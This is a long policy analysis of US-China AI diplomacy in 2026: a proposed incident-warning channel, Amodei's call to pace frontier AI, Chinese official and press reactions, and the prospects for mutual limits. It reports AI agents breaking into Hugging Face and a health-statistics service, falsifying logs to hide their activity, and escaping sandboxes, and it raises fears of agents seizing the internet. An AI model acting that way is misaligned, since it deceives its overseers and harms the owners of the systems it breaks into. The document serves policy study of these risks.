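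Melanie Sisson, also of Brookings, distinguishes accidents during AI research from deliberate attacks that use AI. A government has reason to admit an accident quickly, but not an attack it ordered. She thinks both leaders should hear quickly about any incident affecting nuclear command systems. The two militaries have a separate group on crisis communication, which met for the fourth time on 2–3 November in Washington, according to Global Times' *China, US hold military maritime safety talks in Shanghai* (2026). The AI channel would need a link to that group.

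Each government also needs people who can understand the message, and Triolo suggests dedicated technical staff in existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The obvious American candidate is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which already tests frontier models. In China, the national computer emergency response centre would probably be a better choice than CnAISDA, which had no dedicated staff when Singer and colleagues examined it in 2025.

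Finally, a warning has to be useful without disclosing too much. Triolo thinks the channel could survive periods of tension, but that this depends on how well it protects sensitive information. An account of how an agent escaped its sandbox would help the other side fix its own sandboxes, but it might also reveal how capable the model is and which software flaw it exploited.

### When an agent breaks into a foreign network

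In June 2026, an OpenAI model entered non-public parts of Australia's Medicare Statistics Reporting Service during an internal training and evaluation exercise. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the model accessed records tied to individual patients. Suppose the same thing happened to a Chinese province's health portal while the channel was working.

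1. Someone notices. The developer may not be first. After its agents broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI took until 20 July to work out that they were probably responsible, four days after Hugging Face had disclosed the attack. Those agents had also tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.
2. The developer stops the run, preserves the records and tells the US government. Without a legal duty, its lawyers might advise it to wait.
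3. American officials decide whether to notify Beijing. Under Triolo's trigger they would, because the access was unauthorised. Under Chan's they probably wouldn't, because nobody was harmed.
4. A notice goes to the Chinese contact point. It gives the time of the intrusion, the systems and network addresses involved, and whether the agent is still active. It leaves out the model's design, but it may have to identify the flaw in the portal, since the Chinese need to repair it.
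5. Chinese technicians compare the notice with their own records and ask questions. Their leaders decide whether they believe it.

The last step is the hardest because an intrusion from American servers looks much like espionage to the province, and a spy agency caught in the act could easily blame its AI. EconoTimes reports that Christopher LaRoche argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the governments have no shared criteria for when to give notice and no common understanding of how to respond, so one side could misread a technical failure as an attack.

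A US notice that an intrusion was accidental is much more credible if it arrives before Beijing complains. Suppose, for illustration, that a Chinese analyst who finds the intrusion thinks there is a 20% chance that it was an accident. If Washington would volunteer a notice after 80% of accidents but only 10% of deliberate attacks, an unprompted notice raises that chance to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.08), or about 67%. If the notice comes only after Beijing has complained, Washington might also claim an accident after 50% of its deliberate attacks, and the chance rises only to 0.16 / (0.16 + 0.40), or about 29%. The channel would therefore lose most of its value if Washington waited to be certain about what had happened before using it.

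The reverse case, in which a Chinese company's agent breaks into an American hospital, is harder. The company would report to the internet regulator or another security body, but the vice premier in charge of the dialogue handles trade. Someone would have to pass the report from one part of the Chinese state to the other, though security officials would likely want to keep it quiet. The same reluctance exists in Washington, but a foreign victim or an American journalist has a better chance of making an incident public there.

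Even a perfect exchange of warnings would not oblige the developer to keep the run stopped. But the channel could give each government a series of small promises to keep, and some evidence of how often the other country's developers lose control of their agents. If the alerts were frequent and alarming, leaders on both sides might decide the race was more dangerous than they had thought.

### Bessent's speech and the Shenzhen meeting

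Bessent gave the fullest American description of the dialogue on 10 November, in prepared remarks to the National Committee on US-China Relations in New York. He expected the two sides to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release and for "keeping human judgment firmly in command", according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He said the dialogue was also meant to prevent "a misunderstanding between our two systems", and that the two sides had agreed to set up a direct channel for warnings of serious incidents. He warned that Americans should "harbor no illusions" about their differences with China.

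Testing before release is a useful subject because the two governments could later use a shared test as the measure for a shared limit. But exchanging methods is the least demanding level of cooperation, and China didn't mention this work in its public summary of the dialogue. A week after the speech, neither government had publicly said who would staff the channel or what would count as a reportable incident.

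Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November, around the time of a summit of Pacific economies that China hosted. Xi called on the two countries to strengthen coordination against AI's safety risks and to ensure that AI "always remains under human control", according to Global Times (2026), which cites Xinhua. The presidents also agreed to draw up an action plan for what they call a constructive relationship of strategic stability. That plan could eventually put the AI promises in writing, though it isn't clear from the published accounts whether it will cover AI.

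Trump spoke of "minimal" guardrails but did not define them. VOA's coverage of the summit reported that he has declared US opposition to "any form of globalist regulation or anything to control or stifle" AI. He also said at the summit that "we have to watch it" and "we have to be careful", so he wasn't dismissing every danger. But undefined guardrails can't constrain anyone, and his objection to global regulation would rule out most of what the scientists at Venice had proposed. Washington had also tightened its chip controls three days before the meeting.

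The most concrete result came out the next day, on American television. Bessent told CNBC that Trump and Xi had agreed on human involvement in military uses of AI. He put it in at least three ways, which The Straits Times quotes in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*:

- humans should be involved in "any military decisions that SI makes";
- AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions";
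- no major military operation should begin "without a human being involved".

These are different rules. Suppose a general orders an attack and a swarm of drones then chooses its own targets. The attack complies with the last version, because a person launched the operation. It breaks the first, and may break the second, depending on what counts as a major action. Centrum.cz raises the similar question of whether a commander would have to confirm every strike or could approve the operation as a whole.

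No written statement from the talks includes the understanding, according to VOA. The Chinese foreign ministry's account mentions human control of AI in general but does not mention limits on military systems. Neither government has explained how the arrangement would work or be monitored, as TechRadar notes in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*. If both sides accepted Bessent's account, the understanding would cover far more than the 2024 nuclear understanding, but it is much weaker in form because both governments put the 2024 promise in writing.

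Beijing may have left it out because Xi agreed to something vaguer than Bessent described, or because the Chinese armed forces, which have reason to object, didn't want it in writing. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think tank, told VOA that the People's Liberation Army has sought to use AI to decide and act faster than its adversaries. He also warned that commanders under wartime pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless clear limits reserve certain decisions for people. All three of Bessent's versions would allow a person to approve whatever the machine recommends.

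Bessent said the understanding had nothing to do with competition, and that American laboratories needed to keep their lead because it was the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models used in cyberattacks. His position is consistent, since each side can keep a person in the loop and still want to have the more powerful system. Promises about particular uses therefore don't lead naturally to limits on development.

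### The session due in November

No public report has confirmed that the second session of the dialogue took place. United Daily News reported that the two sides had scheduled it for 27 November and that their teams were working on the agenda and list of participants. As of 17 November, the governments had not announced a separate date for it.

Officials could have met without publicity, but that would have been a change from earlier practice. In September the Chinese commerce ministry announced the first session of the AI dialogue the day after the trade round ended. When a new working group on agriculture met in Beijing on 23–24 November, the ministry reported it the following day, according to Ámbito's *China y EEUU avanzan en negociaciones por el comercio agrícola*. The lack of an announcement about another AI session is therefore a modest reason to suspect a delay. It could also reflect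 the looser American wording. The White House had promised an "exchange" by November, which The Korea Times thought seemed to refer to the presidents' own meeting in Shenzhen, while the Chinese commerce ministry had promised another session of the dialogue.

A short delay would not mean much by itself. Sisson expected no major breakthrough in November, and Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology thought the realistic goal was a conversation about how each country sees the risks and what it can do at home to reduce them. A missed meeting with no new date would be more worrying, because the two sides still have to write the channel's rules and would presumably do so in the dialogue. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

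Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's limited results may already be close to the most the two governments can agree on. He argues that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up, which complicates any cooperation. His explanation fits the record well, since both governments have accepted promises that don't affect the race and have been vaguest where a promise might affect who wins. But the record doesn't show that Beijing would refuse a limit, because neither government has published anything showing that Washington has proposed one.

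## Beijing's response to the September 2026 call to slow frontier AI

By September 2026, no American official was publicly known to have offered China a limit on frontier AI. But on 12 September, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the American company Anthropic, published an essay arguing that the industry had to slow down and that a worldwide slowdown would require China's cooperation. Chinese officials and state newspapers responded within two days. Their responses are the closest thing to a direct test of how Beijing would treat an offer of mutual restraint, though Amodei could not commit the US government to anything and also asked it to keep China behind.

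### What Amodei asked for

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since the summer because AI systems were increasingly helping to build their successors. The second was that the July intrusion at Hugging Face had convinced him that a more capable but equally misaligned swarm of agents could do catastrophic damage. He worried that such a swarm could take over the entire internet within 6 to 12 months. He had changed his mind since the start of the year, when he wrote that authoritarian countries would keep going if democracies stopped and that he saw no way to persuade them otherwise.

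By "pacing" he did not mean a halt. Companies would keep training models but take enough time to make them safe, and outsiders would confirm that they had. He thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the danger. His plan has three steps, which need not come strictly in order:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its own employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents. Anthropic committed itself to this step without waiting for others.
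2. Companies in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government support where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, taking seriously how hard it is to verify compliance.

The third step is mainly about China. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that Amodei would begin with narrow agreements, such as a ban on AI help with biological weapons and compulsory tests of powerful models before release. A more ambitious agreement might set a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which would be mutual restraint in the full sense.

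Amodei attached conditions, however. He asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or chipmaking equipment, and to act against smuggling and Chinese use of data centres abroad. He also wanted to stop Chinese companies from copying American models through unauthorised distillation, in which a developer trains a model on a stronger model's answers. He argued that widening the American lead over the next three to five years could create more room to negotiate limits later. He thought democracies should slow down only as far as they could without losing that lead, according to *AI“踩不踩刹车”，怎么都得扯上中国* (2026), an article from the Shanghai news site Guancha. He feared that China would promise to slow down, break its word and end up dominant.

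Under the plan, negotiators would wait three to five years for a stronger position, and would start too late if agents could seize the internet within a year. The narrow agreements partly address this problem, but they don't limit the speed of development.

Two months later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) again called for coordination with China "while also holding the line on export controls", and welcomed the new incident channel. He also proposed American legislation that would include a speed limit to prevent full recursive self-improvement. Such a law would be better evidence of American intentions than an essay, because Beijing could watch it in operation.

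### What Chinese officials said

"Fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition will only disrupt the process of global AI governance," foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said on Monday 14 September, according to The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's 'fearmongering' about China* (2026). A Reuters journalist had asked him about both the call to slow frontier development and the claim that Chinese superiority in AI could endanger national security. In the published accounts, Guo responded only to the claim about China. The Chinese wording in United Daily News is closer to "spreading threat narratives" than to "fearmongering", which suggests that he was objecting to the portrayal of China rather than dismissing fears about AI. A day later he cited China's updated risk framework when asked about American warnings of catastrophe, so he was evidently not treating the danger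 itself as invented.

The commerce ministry may have been answering Washington rather than Amodei, but accounts differ. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei's AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, cites the Global Times, a state-run tabloid, as reporting that the ministry called the essay further proof that the United States was pursuing "technological hegemony in AI". The Associated Press account in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026) mentions the ministry only as rejecting an accusation about distillation that American security agencies had made a few days earlier. In both accounts, the ministry complains about access to technology. This matters because the ministry runs China's trade talks and would help negotiate any exchange of chips for limits.

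Chen Yixin, the minister of state security, is the most senior official in this group. He posted an article on Sunday 13 September, a day after Amodei's essay, but he may have written it for China's Cybersecurity Week, which opened the next day. Chen warned that AI in the hands of "hostile forces" could threaten China's "political, institutional, and ideological security". Citing the abilities of models from Anthropic and OpenAI, he wrote that certain countries and organisations could now find software flaws at scale and carry out complex hacking, which put China's critical infrastructure at serious risk. He also accused foreign spy agencies of using AI to harvest Chinese data, and called for China to speed up work on a system for preventing and managing AI security risks.

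In the passages that the Associated Press quotes, Chen worries about what enemies could do with AI, the "security" side of *anquan*, rather than about AI that nobody controls. A minister who thinks American models can break into Chinese power stations has good reason to want American developers to slow down, and equally good reason to want Chinese models that can match theirs. He will probably prefer the matching models unless he believes that an American slowdown is real.

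### The state press and Liu Chong

State newspapers were free to be ruder, and their commentary is not binding, but it shows which arguments Beijing was content to see in print. In an editorial on 13 September, the Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China's Global Times blasts Anthropic's calls to slow AI*. The Hong Kong news site HK01 gives more of the reasoning in *Anthropic籲放緩AI發展 環時：美國「科技右翼」端出冷戰劇本*. The editorial accepted that rapid progress had created a danger of losing control, and called this a problem for all humanity. It accused Amodei of wanting to stifle China's technology first, widen the gap, and only then negotiate a conditional joint slowdown. It also argued that pacing AI development without China would be meaningless because China is such a large supplier of AI.

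That summary of Amodei's sequence is hostile but not far from what he proposed. The last argument leaves some room for agreement, since objecting to pacing without China does not rule out pacing with it. But the editorial doesn't describe any version China would accept.

The paper also ran a report quoting three Chinese researchers. One of them, Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University, pointed out that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models. She is right that Anthropic would gain if Washington hampered its Chinese rivals. That is a reason to examine Amodei's case for chip controls closely, but it doesn't make the case wrong. It has less bearing on his proposal to slow down, which would also hold back Anthropic.

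In *阿莫迪要让AI前沿减速成为束缚中国AI发展的牢笼* (2026), Hu Xijin, a former editor of the Global Times, wrote that he believed Amodei did want to reduce danger by slowing down, but also wanted to make the slowdown a cage for Chinese AI. Hu argued that geopolitics still shapes AI more than AI shapes geopolitics, so Chinese readers should ask how Washington would use a slowdown. He saw the danger mainly in the American laboratories, where computing power had grown faster than the means of control. On that view, American companies need to slow down for themselves, and China has little reason to give anything up for it.

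China Daily, the Party's main English-language newspaper, was just as suspicious of the motive. Its writers compared the proposed coordination to a club that drafts its rules before announcing the guest list, as quoted in Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. But they concluded that the two countries should cooperate "where neither can manage the consequences alone", and recommended starting with the planned dialogue. Because the paper's readers are mainly foreign, this friendlier conclusion is weaker evidence than it would have been in a Chinese-language paper.

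The most open answer came from Liu Chong, who works at a think tank under Chen's ministry. He suggested that China and the United States develop shared terms for AI risks, including terms for when developers should slow or halt training. This goes further than any official response because it assumes that training should stop in some circumstances. It also addresses an obstacle to agreement, since negotiators who use *anquan* on one side and "superintelligence" on the other can easily sign the same sentence and mean different things by it.

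The Center for American Progress, an American think tank, similarly recommended that the Trump administration explore pacing with Beijing. It proposed that the two governments define the "genuine security threat" from frontier AI that would oblige them to take steps to slow down, and set a date for a working group on how each side uses tests and restrictions. The definition would be useful only if it specified a test, a result that triggers action, and someone trusted to run the test. For example, the governments might agree that a developer must suspend training if its model copies itself out of a sealed environment in a specified fraction of trials. They would still have to decide whether the rule covered models that a company uses only internally.

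Liu does not speak for the ministry, and scholars at state think tanks sometimes propose ideas because officials can disown them. His affiliation still makes the proposal more interesting than it would be from a university professor, since a security ministry would have to accept any arrangement that let outsiders see what Chinese laboratories were doing. But agreeing on what "halt" means would not require Chinese developers to do anything until the government also agreed to order one.

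### Trump's refusal

Amodei had more support among American executives than in the White House. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk backed some form of slowing or oversight. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, replied that if Anthropic and OpenAI really thought their models were dangerous, they could slow down on their own. He thought it was worth giving up some performance for reliability. He has a point about safety work that customers will pay for, but his argument doesn't hold for delays that let a rival overtake.

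Trump rejected the call on 13 September, a day before the Chinese foreign ministry spoke. He said that the United States was leading China and that "whoever wins AI wins". The next day he described efforts to slow AI development as part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead.

Beijing was therefore never in a position to accept. Trump had already refused the domestic half of the plan, which left Chinese officials with the chip controls and no American slowdown to offset them. Even a Chinese government that wanted mutual restraint would have gained nothing by saying yes to Amodei, and might have annoyed Trump ten days before the two presidents were due to meet.

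Trump cited China as his reason for not slowing down, while the Global Times objected to a slowdown designed to preserve the American lead.

### Why the lead gets in the way

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute, quoted in The Korea Times, expects Beijing to ask how it is supposed to work with Washington on safety while Washington limits China's access to computing power. The question is difficult because a limit on AI can preserve, widen or remove a lead, depending on the terms negotiators set.

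Suppose American developers score 106 on a hypothetical capability scale, Chinese developers score 100, and each side gains one point a month. The American lead is then six points, or six months.

| Arrangement | United States after two years | China after two years | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limits | 130 | 124 | 6 |
| Both freeze at once | 106 | 100 | 6 |
| Both slow to half a point a month | 118 | 112 | 6 |
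| The United States slows to half a point, and chip controls hold China to a quarter | 118 | 106 | 12 |
| Both may advance to 112 and no further | 112 | 112 | 0 |

A freeze leaves the gap the same size as it would have been without limits but removes China's chance of closing it, so officials in Beijing would see it as an offer to make them permanently second. A shared speed limit looks fair because the same number applies to everyone, but China would need twelve months instead of six to cross the six-point gap. Only the common ceiling lets China catch up. Amodei's combination resembles the fourth row of the table.

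The ceiling would also be the hardest arrangement for Washington to accept. While the United States is ahead, it can tolerate being deceived for a while, because a Chinese developer that broke the agreement would first have to catch up. Once both countries are at 112, whichever one breaks the agreement takes the lead immediately. The arrangement Beijing would find fairest therefore needs the most inspection, and neither country has shown any sign of accepting inspectors from the other in its laboratories.

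In the assurance game, a comfortable American lead can make Washington readier to offer restraint by lowering the confidence it needs in Chinese restraint from two-thirds to one-half. But the same lead makes mutual restraint less attractive to Beijing. If Beijing values mutual restraint at 3.5 instead of 4, it needs to be 80% confident that Washington will hold back. At 3 or less, it will race even if it is certain that the Americans would keep their word.

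Supporters of controls reply that a narrow lead would be worse. Anthropic argued in May 2026 that democracies hold a substantial lead in computing power, which it called the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and that they should not squander it. If that lead vanished, American companies would feel they had no time for safety work, and Beijing might see no need to bargain. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* accepts that controls have slowed China's progress, but argues that they only delay China's getting very powerful AI. If so, relief from controls is most valuable to Beijing now, and Washington would do better to trade it soon than to wait three to five years.

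The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that slowing American developers would also slow Chinese ones, who would have less capable American models to learn from or steal. To the extent that this is true, the United States could slow down first without losing its whole lead. How true it is depends partly on how much Chinese developers gain from distillation, which is disputed. In September the FBI and two other American agencies accused Chinese developers of "aggressive, malicious" efforts to extract capabilities from Claude and GPT models. China's commerce ministry called the claims groundless and said many AI companies use distillation. If the agencies are right about the scale, Chinese progress depends more on American progress than Chinese officials acknowledge.

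### What Washington could trade

American policy on chips has been less consistent than either Amodei or the Global Times suggests. In December 2025 Trump said Nvidia could sell its H200, a powerful chip though not its newest, to approved Chinese customers if the US government received 25% of the proceeds. In January 2026 the Commerce Department began reviewing licence applications for such chips case by case. But on 16 November Washington tightened its rules on remote access, through which Chinese companies use advanced chips in data centres outside China.

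No one able to supply Beijing with more computing power had publicly offered it in return for verified limits on what Chinese developers build with it. Trump was willing to sell some chips but did not ask for restraint in return, and Amodei wanted restraint without chip sales.

Such a trade would be awkward because China could resume a suspended training run in a day, while the United States could not recall chips that were already in Chinese data centres. Negotiators could arrange for the chips to be released in small batches as each side kept its promises, much as Jervis recommended for large bargains.

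Remote access to chips would suit the purpose better. The owner of a data centre can cut off a customer who breaks the rules, and can see roughly how much computing power the customer uses, which would help to detect a training run above an agreed size. The rule of November 2026 tightened limits on remote access, the kind of access Washington could most safely have offered. There was a case for the rule, since rented chips can train a dangerous model as well as bought ones, but remote access was worth keeping as something to offer in negotiations.

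### How much the refusal tells

Beijing's rejection of Amodei's terms is very weak evidence of whether it would accept equal ones. Almost any government would object to a plan that a foreign executive had designed to keep it behind. If 95% of governments willing to reciprocate and 99% of unwilling ones would have objected, an analyst who had put the chance that Beijing was willing at 30% should lower it only to about 29%.

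No reported statement by a Chinese official offers to accept a common ceiling if Washington lifts its chip controls. This omission is slightly more informative than what officials said. Because Trump already opposed any slowdown, the offer would have carried little risk, and it would have made China look like the responsible power. If 25% of willing governments and only 10% of unwilling ones would have made such an offer, its absence lowers the same 30% estimate to about 26%.

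That is a small drop, and there are innocent explanations. Two days is a short time for the Chinese bureaucracy to settle a position on stopping AI development. Officials may also have disliked admitting how much they needed American chips, or wanted to save any offer for a negotiation in which they could get something in return. But by the Shenzhen meeting in November they had had enough time to settle a position, and they had still made no such offer in public.

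## The case for and against expecting China to reciprocate

By late November 2026, neither government had publicly offered the other a limit on frontier AI, so any forecast of Beijing's response must rest on its interests, institutions and record. Observers drew opposite conclusions from the same events, and several changed their minds as AI models improved.

### How opinion moved

People who wanted the United States to stay ahead generally took China's ambition for granted. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who wrote in an essay against AI safety regulation that "the single greatest risk of AI is China wins global dominance". In June 2024 Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made a more careful case that took loss of control seriously. He wanted the United States to compete fiercely so that it could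 "cash in" part of a healthy lead to spend longer on safety, and negotiate an international safety regime from a position of strength. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, reply that he seemed to assume China would not start a preventive war and that Washington could then intimidate or disarm it at an acceptable cost. Under his plan, China would be giving in to American pressure more than reciprocating American restraint.

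Several specialists doubted that China was racing. In the second half of 2025, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh of Cambridge University and the independent researcher Kristy Loke wrote in The Wire China that most of China's influential policy advisers did not think artificial general intelligence (AGI) was imminent, and that its leaders had not made AGI a national target. They saw "a strong appetite for cooperation on risks". In October 2026 Rendall and his co-authors still thought that China did not appear bent on racing to superintelligence, but theirs is not a fully independent assessment because it relies partly on Ó hÉigeartaigh's work.

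Even if China isn't racing to build AGI, it may not be willing to hold back. If Chinese leaders doubted in 2025 that AGI was near, they could easily have promised not to build it, but they would also have seen little reason to ask the United States for the same promise. As they come to believe AGI is near, they should become both more afraid of it and more tempted to build it. By September 2026 the Framework was describing early signs of recursive self-improvement, so evidence from 2025 about what Beijing wasn't trying to build may already be out of date.

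The scientists most worried about catastrophe have tended to base their case for cooperation on shared interests. Hinton said in Shanghai in July 2025 that governments would not work together where their interests clash, as they do over cyberattacks, but would cooperate to prevent an AI takeover because none of them wants one. Yoshua Bengio said before the New Delhi summit of February 2026 that an international agreement was "in the rational interest of various countries", according to Transformer's *Yoshua Bengio*. He didn't expect a treaty at the summit, but grew more optimistic as evidence of the risks built up.

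*AI 2027*, a scenario published in April 2025, forecast a race ending in either human extinction or an irreversible concentration of power. *AI 2040: Plan A*, published by the same group in July 2026, proposes a way out of that race, in which Washington and Beijing make a verified deal that delays superintelligence until 2040. AI Futures Project's announcement, *AI 2040*, calls the plan a recommendation, not a prediction. The group put the chance of something like it happening at 5–20%, according to *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an 80,000 Hours interview with its leader, Daniel Kokotajlo. Lawfare reports that he has since changed his estimate.

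That range covers the willingness of both governments, so it implies a higher chance that Beijing would agree if Washington asked. If, for illustration, there were a 25% chance of a serious American proposal, the range would put the chance of Beijing accepting it between 20% and 80%. Even people who have spent a year on the question are very unsure how China would respond.

Kokotajlo also changed his mind about who should act first, and now thinks the United States should regulate its own companies and then invite China to match it. Max Tegmark, who heads the Future of Life Institute, had made a similar proposal in October 2024, suggesting that each country impose binding safety standards at home in its own interest. Under either approach, the United States would learn how China responds to actual American limits instead of guessing beforehand.

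Carnegie's China specialists have been more consistent. In August 2024 Matt Sheehan wrote that China's views on AI safety were changing quickly. Fourteen months later he and Singer still judged that China put development first. An analysis from the Carnegie Endowment (2026) argued in July that the next breakthroughs in AI testing might come from China and that both countries would gain from sharing them. That optimism concerns sharing safety knowledge, which would require much less of Beijing than accepting a limit.

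### A party that fears losing control

The most common argument for expecting China to reciprocate is based on the Communist Party's wish to stay in power. Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) argues that a rogue AI causing chaos across the country could threaten the Party's rule, so Chinese restraint would be "a cold-blooded calculation" and require no goodwill. Sheehan and Singer made the same connection in 2025, writing that the Party fears, among other things, that AI could escape human control and therefore Party control.

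But leaders who prize control might also want superintelligence because it could give them more control. Aschenbrenner feared that it could make totalitarian rule permanent, and Rendall and colleagues consider this fear reasonable, given how much such a system could do to coerce and manipulate people. A government that has invested heavily in surveillance may find that prospect attractive.

Which motive is stronger depends on whether Chinese leaders expect the system to obey them. An obedient system would help them rule more effectively than any police force, but one that hid its aims would threaten the state from within. Incidents therefore matter more to this argument than declarations. Helen Toner, who heads Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, thinks "a huge way to influence China" is to show honestly what Americans are observing, and calls the Hugging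 Face attack the most visceral evidence so far. The Center for American Progress suggested that American officials open the AI dialogue with a technical briefing on the attack and take questions from the Chinese side.

The same think tank, however, suspects that Chinese leaders worry less about their own laboratories, which they believe they control, than about an American company rushing out a model under pressure from investors. If so, they have reason to want American restraint and to offer their own only in exchange. That would still be reciprocity, but it would require Washington to actually slow down, since a Chinese government that thinks the danger is American gains little from stopping alone.

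### What the country behind stands to gain

Scott Alexander, who helped write both scenarios, argues in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) that China would accept a joint regime partly because it is losing the race, so "an enforced tie would be in their favor". According to CEOInterviews' *Yoshua Bengio on international cooperation*, Yoshua Bengio told Bloomberg that China wants talks even more than the United States does, because the leading models are American.

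As the previous section showed, this holds for a common ceiling but not for a freeze. Plan A includes a common ceiling that rises over time at the same rate for both countries, and the published research and slower pace at the frontier let other companies and countries catch up. China would therefore have good reason to sign Plan A and much less reason to sign the sort of slowdown Amodei described.

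Sceptics reply that a follower gains even more if only the leader slows down. Trump attributed this motive to Beijing in September 2026. "They want to stop our progress because we're leading China by a lot," he said, according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*. He put the American lead at a year or more.

Kokotajlo's group argues that slowing American developers would slow Chinese ones too. The newsletter article *America First* points out a tension in the usual case against slowing down, since some who warn that China would overtake the United States also say that China's progress comes from copying American models.

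The size of the American lead affects both arguments. If China is far behind and depends on American models, it gains little by racing alone and a great deal from an enforced agreement to stay level, so Washington could expect it to sign and could detect cheating before China caught up. If China is close and can advance without help, it has less reason to sign and more reason to cheat. Trump's estimate of the lead therefore supports making an offer more than it supports refusing to make one. However, a joint American and British evaluation put a leading Chinese model only about six months behind, and Sebastian Mallaby concluded after a reporting trip in China that the two countries were already level, according to *For AI Safety, It's Time to Align With China* (2026), a summary of his essay. Mallaby still favoured working with Beijing, because he thought the United States couldn't stop China's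 advances.

Terms that make China more likely to agree to mutual restraint would make the United States less likely to. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues at MIRI (2025) propose that a coalition led by the two countries restrict the scale of AI training and dangerous research. If China could still catch up to the permitted level, it would gain parity and the United States would lose its lead. Anyone who fears extinction as much as MIRI does would consider that a small loss. A reader commenting on Plan A in Forethought, a research organisation's newsletter, asked whether anyone was working on a deal that would preserve the current balance of power. Such a deal would be easier for Washington to accept but harder for Beijing.

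### The power to stop companies, and the wish to use it

Nobody seriously disputes that the Chinese state can give orders to its AI developers. According to the Carnegie analysis of July 2026, China has the most extensive AI regulations in the world and a flexible system for registering and testing models, which it built without dramatically slowing innovation. That reflects well on the regulators, but it weakens the case for expecting restraint, because regulators who run a system designed to approve nearly every model after testing have had little practice at blocking them.

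An order to stop would also require someone to judge when a model had become too dangerous. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* finds that no single American institution clearly owns model evaluation, release decisions or talks with rivals about reducing risk. Responsibility in China is also divided, among the internet regulator, several ministries, the security services and the armed forces. China's leaders could settle a dispute between agencies faster than Washington could, but they would first have to know about the problem, and a laboratory whose model had misbehaved might be slow to tell them.

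Doubters add that spreading AI through the economy is state policy. Beijing has set "AI Plus" adoption targets, and *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) cites the state-owned Bank of China's announcement of a trillion yuan in AI investment. Ó hÉigeartaigh and Loke draw the opposite conclusion from the same policy. They think the government wants AI mainly to move the economy away from low-cost exports, and they saw no sign of a crash programme to build AGI.

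They are probably right about the aim, and a ceiling on the most capable models would leave most of that programme untouched. But data centres built for hospitals and factories can also train models. Kokotajlo raises this problem for any long agreement, since both countries gain chips with each year of ordinary growth. If the deal then collapsed, they might resume the race with ten or even a hundred times the computing power they had when they stopped. China's adoption policy and the American building boom are therefore both compatible with signing a limit, but each would shorten the time its country needed to break out of one.

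### New words and old promises

Chinese official texts have included calls for AI to stay under human control since at least 2021, and since 2024 some have also described how people might lose that control. The objection is that a government could make such statements whether or not it meant to act on them, and by the four tests set out earlier, this is true of most of them. The best reply is that they at least show Beijing has heard of the danger, since a leadership that hadn't could not respond to an offer based on it.

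Around the start of September 2026, the Chinese state broadcaster CCTV went further and set conditions, in a post that observers widely took as a signal of Beijing's terms for the September talks. CCTV first asked for a distinction between "a genuine security threat" and "merely technological competition". It then said that if the United States wanted to talk about rules, it must prove they were equally effective against American companies. The Center for American Progress, which quotes the post, also describes a Chinese proposal for "joint testing and possible regulation" of capabilities that could cause serious harm.

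This post comes closer than the Framework or the Action Plan to meeting the test of dependence on American conduct, because it specifies something Washington would have to do. It doesn't say what China would do afterwards. "Possible regulation" could mean anything from a paperwork requirement to a halt to training, and a broadcaster's post commits nobody. Still, one would expect to see this sort of text before an offer, and an American negotiator could have asked what it meant.

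Both sides of the argument can cite China's record of keeping promises. In September 2015, Xi and President Obama agreed that neither government would conduct or knowingly support hacking to steal trade secrets for commercial advantage. Security companies saw fewer Chinese intrusions afterwards, though the decline had begun before the agreement. By late 2018, American officials were accusing China of breaking the agreement, which it denied. In a trade deal of January 2020, China promised to buy an additional $200 billion of American goods and services over two years. It fell far short, though the pandemic was a partial excuse.

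China agreed under the Montreal Protocol to stop producing CFC-11, an ozone-depleting gas, by 2010. Scientists using monitoring stations in South Korea and Japan later traced much of a new rise in emissions to eastern China, without needing Chinese permission. The Chinese authorities then cracked down on illegal producers, and emissions fell again. Training an AI model gives off no gas that a neighbouring country could sample, so an AI agreement would need another way to detect violations and prompt enforcement.

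Beijing can also point to broken American promises. Trump withdrew from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran after it had been in operation for only about two years. A Chinese official could reasonably ask whether a limit signed by one president would bind the next, particularly since Trump revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office.

### Washington's part

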